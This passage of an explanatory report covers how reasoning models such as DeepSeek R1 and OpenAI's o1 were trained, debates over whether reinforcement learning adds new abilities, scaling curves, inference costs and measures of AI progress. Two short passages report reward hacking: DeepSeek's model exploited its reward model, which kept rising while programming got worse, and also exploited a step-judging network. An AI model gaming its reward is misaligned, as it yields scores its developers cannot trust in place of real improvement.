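| Following format instructions (%) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests, wins against a reference model (%) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability on AIME. The later stages of R1's training helped much more with following instructions and with open-ended requests, whose answers no program can check. For these requests, DeepSeek used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second RL stage, because training with it for longer led to reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward to score highly. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

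### Longer thinking, sampling and voting

After training, the parameters are fixed, but users can still use more compute on each question. An LLM does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, apart from the processing of earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. A longer chain of thought therefore means more calculation in total, and later tokens can use or correct earlier results.

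R1 solved 61.8 percent of a set of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main LLM before o1, solved 24.7 percent and used an average of 711 tokens.

Developers can also run a model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 percent of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time. Among 64 samples, the right answer will almost always have the most votes. But if the right answer comes up 10 percent of the time and one particular mistake 30 percent, the vote will almost always pick the mistake.

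Voting over 16 samples hardly improved GPT-4o's score on competition problems, although the samples took about 11,400 tokens per problem, more than R1 used for one solution. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 samples raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. At least one of R1's 64 samples was correct on 90 percent of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher than that.

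GPT-4o is a weak comparison for judging R1's training because the two started from different base models. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, scored 39.2 percent on AIME. But Epoch AI notes that V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so the gap between V3 and R1 probably understates what reasoning training added.

Voting works only when answers can match exactly. For essays or computer programs, developers need another way to choose, such as a second model that scores each sample. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives an example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. A version of o1 with extra programming training generated many candidate programs, and OpenAI's selection method chose which to submit. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when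 submissions were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

### The o1 results and OpenAI's two curves

OpenAI compared o1, set to think for as long as possible, with GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample (%) | 9.3 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 (%) | 13.4 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
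| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions (%) | 50.6 | 77.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 88.0 | 90.8 |

The text of the announcement lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 percent, not 9.3, but this difference is small compared with the gap between GPT-4o and o1. o1 reached 93 percent when OpenAI generated 1,000 samples per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. The gains were much smaller outside reasoning. On some language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview, the early version, to GPT-4o.

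OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME with a single sample per problem. One shows how accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other how it rose with the compute spent on thinking at answer time. Both have a logarithmic compute axis, and on both the points lie close to a rising straight line:

accuracy = α + β · log(compute)

For instance, if a tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, the next tenfold increase raises it by another 20. These gains must eventually shrink, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

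A company pays for reinforcement learning once, however many users it serves, but it pays for longer thinking on every question. OpenAI put no figures on the compute axes, so outsiders could not calculate how much a given improvement had cost.

The public saw OpenAI's best AIME score jump from about 10 to 74 percent when the company announced o1. But o1's training chart shows accuracy rising smoothly with compute, so people inside the company could have watched the model improve gradually, though perhaps over only a few weeks.

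### Which parts were old and which were new

Nearly every component of the reasoning models had appeared in earlier work:

| Component | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Transformer | Translation models of 2017 |
| Pretraining on text | GPT-3 and other LLMs |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompts such as "Let's think step by step" (2022) |
| Training on a model's own correct solutions | STaR (2022) |
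| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | InstructGPT (2022) |
| Reinforcement learning with a clear result | AlphaGo and AlphaZero |
| Voting among samples | Self-consistency (2023) |
| Group-relative update | DeepSeekMath (February 2024) |

STaR came especially close to the way reasoning models are trained. It had a model write solutions, kept those with the right answer and trained the model to imitate them. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning also makes wrong solutions less probable and gives more weight to correct solutions to problems the model usually fails.

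ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, describes o1 as fully realising step-by-step prompting, applied both during training and when the model answers. Earlier LLMs could also write out their reasoning on request, but Epoch AI notes that the benefit diminished sharply as the reasoning grew longer.

The new element was mainly the experimental finding that training a strong LLM on a large scale with a simple reward for correct answers greatly improved its reasoning and made long chains of thought worthwhile. Many researchers had suspected that combining reinforcement learning with LLMs would be important. But it was unclear whether reinforcement learning's success in games such as Go would carry over to mathematical reasoning in words, and more elaborate methods had achieved only modest gains.

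DeepSeek tried two of those methods and abandoned both. One rewarded each step of the reasoning, but steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged them. The other was tree search, which AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a network that reliably distinguished promising partial solutions from bad ones. DeepSeek cautions that these failures do not prove the methods can't work.

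This history partly supports Christiano's expectation that weaker versions come first. DeepSeekMath publicly used the same update before o1 appeared, with useful but unspectacular results. The history also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because a gain of five percentage points on a small model did little to show what the same update would do for a much larger one. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives an LLM new abilities or mostly makes it better at using those it already has.

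### Tools and longer tasks

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but DeepSeek expected this to be easy to change. In tool-use training, a model can write a command in the middle of a solution. A program runs the command and adds the result to the text, then the model continues. The final answer can still determine the reward, and the algorithm can still compare a group of attempts at the same problem.

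*DeepDiver* (2025) used the group-relative update in this way to train a model that searches the open web. A year later, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* applied it to solving math problems with tools and used a rule-based program to check the answers.

Longer tasks are harder to train on because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can reward it. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where testing a solution takes a long time. R1 scored 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and V3 scored 42.0 percent. In programming contests, where a program can check solutions quickly, R1's rating was almost 900 points higher than V3's.

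If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million solutions had taken an hour, finishing in a month would have required running about 7,400 attempts at once. The reward would also contain less information per action, because a single success or failure would have to guide hundreds of actions. As remedies, DeepSeek proposed training on successful attempts collected in advance, or letting training continue while slow tests run.

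Some work is expensive to check. Epoch AI gives the example of video editing, where someone with good judgment has to look at the result. A second LLM can act as the judge, but DeepSeek found this reliable mainly for short answers that the judge could compare with a known correct answer. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI worked on general techniques for hard-to-verify tasks as part of its preparation for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest requires full proofs, and DeepSeek had left proof problems out of R1's training.

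## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking each add

Reasoning models look like a continuation of the LLM paradigm if reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, and more like a new paradigm if reinforcement learning creates abilities that the pretrained model lacked. Accuracy on a single attempt can't separate these cases, because a model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time will usually look the same as one that never solves it. Researchers therefore let the models try each problem many times.

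### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows how many problems a model can solve at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

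| Model | Chance on problem 1 (%) | Chance on problem 2 (%) | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2 | 2 | 2 | 99 |
| After RL | 90 | 0 | 45 | 50 |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants one answer per problem. But with 256 answers per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model never solves the second. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one, so it measures what a model can produce rather than how useful it is.

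### Base models catch up after many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL with automatically checked answers, often called RLVR. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The paper also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

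The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then pulled ahead when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model could solve around 9 percent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. The trained models solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems they never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained counterpart could.

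Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing the right numbers, which is possible with hundreds of attempts. They read its solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The results for programming followed the same pattern, and programs that have to pass a set of tests are almost impossible to guess.

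Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The probabilities were high, which suggests the base model could easily have generated those solutions, but the researchers checked only two AIME problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. The small model was therefore capable of better reasoning than RL alone had produced.

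These experiments used models far smaller than R1, and most of the training runs were short. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, or practice on tasks with many steps of interaction, might change the result.

### Longer training and rare successes

The best-known reply is ProRL (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer. The run took about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The model trained on a mixture of reasoning tasks and produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. To keep the long run stable, the team penalised drift from an earlier copy of the model and took steps to preserve variety in its answers.

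In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects when they trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark. RL can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and large gains tend to come on tasks the base model rarely solved.

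The researchers then compared the methods that the 14-billion-parameter model used before and after training, taking 16 solutions from each version to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, an average of 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster binary search.

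If the base model used a method 5 percent of the time, there would still be a 44 percent chance that none of sixteen samples contained it. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that RL can widen coverage by making rare strategies more common, without creating new ones.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses a stricter test. It tracks problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and finds that a noticeable share became solvable during RL, both on a held-out benchmark and on problems similar to the training ones. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses offset more of the gain as training went on. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. However, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the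 time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems on rare occasions.

### When a rare ability becomes a new one

How much this matters depends on how rare the successes were. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length, and argues that RL reaches new solutions by making existing skills more reliable.

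Suppose a solution needs 200 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99 percent, the model would succeed 13 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but nobody could have obtained the full solution from it. So although RL has only improved existing skills, anyone watching for a sudden rise in what AI can do would see a new ability.

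There is less evidence that RL produces ideas of a different kind. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69 percent accuracy on each skill but struggled to combine them, and their accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that required a new solution strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with programming. Its models learned to solve kinds of problems they had rarely solved before and could combine what they had learned, but their accuracy also stayed near zero when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

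Studies of the networks' internal activity also give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured contribution to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Both findings can be true, since they concern different parts of the network. A feature could also have existed before RL and become useful for reasoning only later.

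RL seems to extend the abilities a model gains from pretraining, sometimes a long way. It depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and in these tests it has not yet shown the kind of invention that Byrnes expects from a new learning algorithm. But *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* date from 2025 and tested particular models and training runs, so they don't show what the largest RL runs can do.

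### Dividing the gain between training and thinking

A reasoning model differs from its base model in two ways. Training has changed its parameters, and it writes much longer answers. To separate the effects, Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without an extended chain of thought. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

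Epoch AI expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. It estimated the gain from training by comparing 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and the gain from longer thinking by comparing 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. The two gains were about equal. Because they multiply, an equal split of a tenfold total would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, reached a different answer from the same data in October 2025. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's method counts the gain from that extra length as a gain from training. Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the logarithm of its answer length, found a nearly straight line, and extended it back to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. He counted the gap between the line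 and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score at that length as the gain from training, and the rise along the line as the gain from thinking longer.

| Benchmark | Gain from training (points) | Gain from longer thinking (points) | Share from longer thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63 |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92 |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's answers.

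Ord's correction for length is an improvement, but Epoch AI splits a gain measured in multiples of compute, while Ord splits one measured in percentage points. When a model's score rises slowly with pretraining, a few percentage points can correspond to a large multiple of compute, so their shares could differ even with perfect data.

The order of the calculation matters too. Suppose the scores on a test were as follows, with the base model's scores invented and the gains after RL matching Ord's for MATH:

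| Model | Short answers (%) | Long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40 | 42 |
| After RL | 46 | 74 |

Ord counts RL training first, which gives it 6 points and leaves 28 for longer thinking. If longer thinking is counted first, it gets only 2 points and training gets the other 32. Most of the gain comes from the combination, because longer thinking helps much more after RL. Ord agrees that RL made the longer chains of thought possible. His division is the right one for working out what each answer costs, but it doesn't show that RL contributed little.

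### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's chart for o1 showed accuracy rising in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute. Khatri and colleagues studied what happens over longer runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They describe the share of problems solved, R, as a function of RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share that the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With invented values of R₀ = 20 percent, A = 60 percent, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the curve gives:

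| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Problems solved (%) | Gain from the last tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6 | |
| 10,000 | 40.0 | 16.4 |
| 100,000 | 56.4 | 16.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6 | 3.2 |

The first three points lie on a straight line, and extending it gives a predicted solve rate of 73 percent at a million GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Cheng and colleagues tested predictions on two smaller runs. The gains levelled off in one run, as the formula predicts, but in the other a straight line predicted them better, up to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for programming and planning.

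The ceiling is specific to one model, set of problems and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise finds that the returns to RL depend on how well the problems suit the base model, as well as on total compute.

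Better pretraining also gives RL a better start. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) pretrained small models with budgets that differed by a factor of 1,000, then trained them on worked solutions to puzzles to prepare them for RL. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining were still ahead after training on the solutions. An RL ceiling therefore doesn't stop AI progress in general, but raising it takes new ideas, more varied problems or a stronger base model.

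### The end of cheap growth

As Amodei pointed out, RL started from a very small base. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's RL stage used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI used ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, which it released four months earlier.

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You worked out how long such rapid growth could last. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports his estimate that reasoning stages typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, while the largest complete training runs exceeded 10^26. Closing that gap takes two or three tenfold increases, so at one every three to five months, RL would catch up within about 6 to 15 months. After that, he expected RL compute to grow about fourfold a year, in line with total training compute. This would be an abrupt slowdown,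 because tenfold growth every three to five months amounts to between 250-fold and 10,000-fold a year.

At least one company seems to have reached the limit early. In July 2025, a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that its RL stage had used about as much compute as pretraining. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached it but were probably close. A tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9 percent to the total training cost when RL costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, but it makes the total 5.5 times as large when the two cost the same.

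RL has continued to bring gains since then. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL updates, and that performance also improved smoothly on problems the model had not trained on. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that the model kept its variety of reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to test this properly, because the base models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the RL-trained models. Meta's charts also don't show how much compute the gains took, only the number of updates.

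Ord argued that further RL would be an inefficient way to increase capability. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord took the slope for RL to be half the slope for thinking, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in thinking. Later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 seemed to him to fit this pattern.

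Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few points. Small errors also change the estimate a great deal. For example, the rounded scores just given put it nearer 4,000-fold than 10,000-fold. Epoch AI adds that the slope depends on the method. The best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as an older one, though with far less compute than o1 used. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

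### How long high costs last

Ord concluded that adding compute would bring less progress than before. He thought that pretraining was no longer growing as it used to and that cheap growth in RL was nearly over, which left longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into capability. Companies pay for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord adds that charts of the ever longer tasks AI systems can complete leave out the cost of completing them.

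Epoch AI agrees with much of this, including that longer thinking is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL for tasks a model can already do. It also holds that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of thinking would have allowed before, largely because they can now make good use of a long series of steps. Those tasks take a lot of compute at first.

It disagrees about how long they stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first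 do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

Companies contribute to the decline by distilling large models into smaller ones, running them with more efficient software and buying better chips. They can also train models to reason more briefly. Meta, for example, rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalised long thinking. On AIME the model at first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its solutions again.

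Epoch AI concedes that the trend could slow. Small models may never handle some long tasks well, and distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

A higher cost is also less of a problem if the AI is doing more work. Epoch AI cites Greenblatt's point that the cost should be compared with paying a person. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and its cost per task rises tenfold, it costs the same relative to a person as before. The cost of longer thinking becomes a limit when it rises faster than a person's pay for the same job.

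The dispute affects how sudden a jump would feel outside the AI companies. At $50,000 a task, only a few customers would use a new ability, and it would take a year or two for the price to fall to what most businesses could afford. The AI companies could use it for their own research during that time.

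## How far reasoning models departed from the earlier trend

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, so researchers now have more than two years of results. On measures with enough earlier data to show a trend, those first models were between zero and about two years ahead of it. On several measures, progress then continued two to three times as fast as before.

### A tenfold gain in training compute

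In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary LLM would have needed to match a reasoning model. It fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve relating pretraining compute to the score on a benchmark for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then used the curve to find the compute that would have produced the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the ordinary model's compute to get the compute-equivalent gain.

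In its simplest form, such a curve is a straight line once the score is expressed as log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k · log10(C) + constant

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the compute, and k is the rise in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose reasoning training raises a score from 50 to 75 percent. The log-odds rise from 0 to 1.1, so if k is 1.1, the improvement is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. If k is half as large, it is equivalent to a 100-fold increase. A moderate error in the steepness of the curve therefore causes a very large error in the estimated gain, and Epoch AI had few models to fit each curve to.

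The comparison covered GPT-4o against o1-preview, two settings of o1, and o3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and a mock version of AIME. On GPQA, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Across all the estimates, gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the ordinary ones, so extra training compute cannot explain a gain of this size.

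Epoch AI called several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 grew out of GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1. The gain also depends on how long the model is allowed to think, so no single number describes it. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Later GPT models were better partly because OpenAI had improved its methods, but the curve attributes all their progress to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, so Epoch AI gets too low a figure when it uses the curve to estimate the compute needed to match a reasoning model.

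### Converting the gain into years

If companies increase the training compute of their leading models fivefold a year, a tenfold gain equals 1.4 years of growth in compute (log(10)/log(5)). If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same gain equals 0.85 years of growth.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Years of compute growth (5-fold a year) | Years of compute and algorithmic growth (15-fold a year) |
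|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the earlier trend already included a steady supply of new methods. Greenblatt's rule that two years of progress equal a 400-fold gain gives a similar estimate, about 0.8 years.

AI Impacts would also subtract the time that passed between the two models. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o. If o1-preview already had the full tenfold gain, the discontinuity was about half a year, or 1.1 years if only compute counts.

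Even on the more generous conversion, which ignores algorithmic progress, AI Impacts' threshold of ten years would require a gain of about 10 million, which a benchmark could hardly measure. On the invented curve above, a model that started at 50 percent would score 99.95 percent after a gain of that size, and errors in a typical answer key would make that gain indistinguishable from a far smaller one. This problem does not affect the low estimates for reasoning models, because the models scored well below the maximum on GPQA.

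### Eight curves and four measures

A compute-equivalent gain compares two models and cannot show whether progress afterwards was faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses that question with four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
- The time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. The research organisation METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person.
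- A mathematics index combines several tests, from high-school competition problems to FrontierMath.
- WeirdML V2 tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools.

To put models that took different tests on one scale, Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that the chance of model i answering question j correctly is

σ(a_j · (θ_i − b_j))

where σ is the sigmoid function, θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model can then earn a high rating by solving a few hard problems, even if it never took the easier tests that older models took.

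Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another could change slope once but not jump. A third consisted of two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The remaining five grew steeper over time, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early models only and used it to predict later ones. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. It mainly compared the curves' prediction errors over the following six months. It also removed single results, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve then did best.

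On the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. The line for reasoning models showed a one-off jump and was roughly two to three times as steep. But several steepening curves with no jump also predicted well on individual measures, so the study is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it jumped. The two-line fit also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses prior knowledge of which models belong to the new group.

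A single straight line described the WeirdML V2 results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

### The jump on the capabilities index

In a later Epoch AI update, with data up to 1 September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 points, the record when Anthropic released it in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6 twelve weeks later, and o1 reached 142.7 in December.

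The size in years depends on how fast the index had been rising before. In an analysis that goes back to December 2021, Epoch AI put the earlier rate at about 8 points a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the record rose by only 3 points a year. After subtracting the time that passed since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two rates give these discontinuities:

| Earlier rate (points a year) | o1-mini (years) | o1 and o1-mini counted as one advance (years) |
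|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

An earlier edition of the index gave GPT-4 a slightly lower score, which raises the slower rate to 3.3 points a year and cuts o1-mini's jump to 1.8 years. The scores are also uncertain. The 90 percent interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be less than half as large as it looks.

Neither baseline is ideal. The rate of 8 points relies on old models with scores on few of the tests. The rate of 3 points starts at GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its time, so progress in the following years looks slow. A compromise is to compare Epoch AI's two fitted lines on the day o1-mini came out. The line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress along the lower line.

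A simpler check, which needs no baseline, is how long non-reasoning models took to catch up with reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, passed o1-mini's score in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini came out, but remained five points behind o1. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its data can't show how long non-reasoning models would have taken to reach o1's score.

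The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. The timing of this acceleration is less clear than its size. Epoch AI's best estimate of a single date when the trend became steeper was 8 April 2024. The 90 percent interval ended on 19 August, more than three weeks before o1-preview was released.

The method explains part of this. Epoch AI required the old and new lines to meet, so the fit could not include a jump. Without a jump, the line has to steepen early to reach the high scores of late 2024. But ordinary LLMs had also begun to improve faster. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, their top score rose by about 11 points a year, almost four times the rate of the preceding 15 months. Reasoning models may have contributed to this, since companies can train ordinary LLMs on solutions that reasoning models write. But that cannot explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet,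 which came out before any public reasoning model.

### The length of tasks

METR has a model attempt software tasks that skilled people have completed or whose length experts have estimated. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to task difficulty, and the model may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

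*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
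| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so the figure for all models since 2019 includes the fast recent years. The choice of tasks also affects the result. With the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

The first reasoning models barely stand out on this measure. In METR's original results, which Epoch AI reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview had one of 22.2 minutes in September. At the old doubling time, that increase would have taken seven weeks, but it took twelve. In October an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still an ordinary LLM, set a new record of 29.6 minutes. The full o1 then reached 39.2 minutes in December. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty of each result, but the results show no sign of a jump equal to a year or more of progress at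 the earlier rate.

o1-preview's small lead is consistent with the jump between Epoch AI's two trend lines. The lead is measured against the best model available just before it, while the jump is the distance between two trends fitted over several years. Someone who followed only the best score to date would have noticed faster progress during 2025 but little unusual in September 2024.

In 2024, the record time horizon also passed through a range where it is easier to extend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold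 increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range, and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was near the top.

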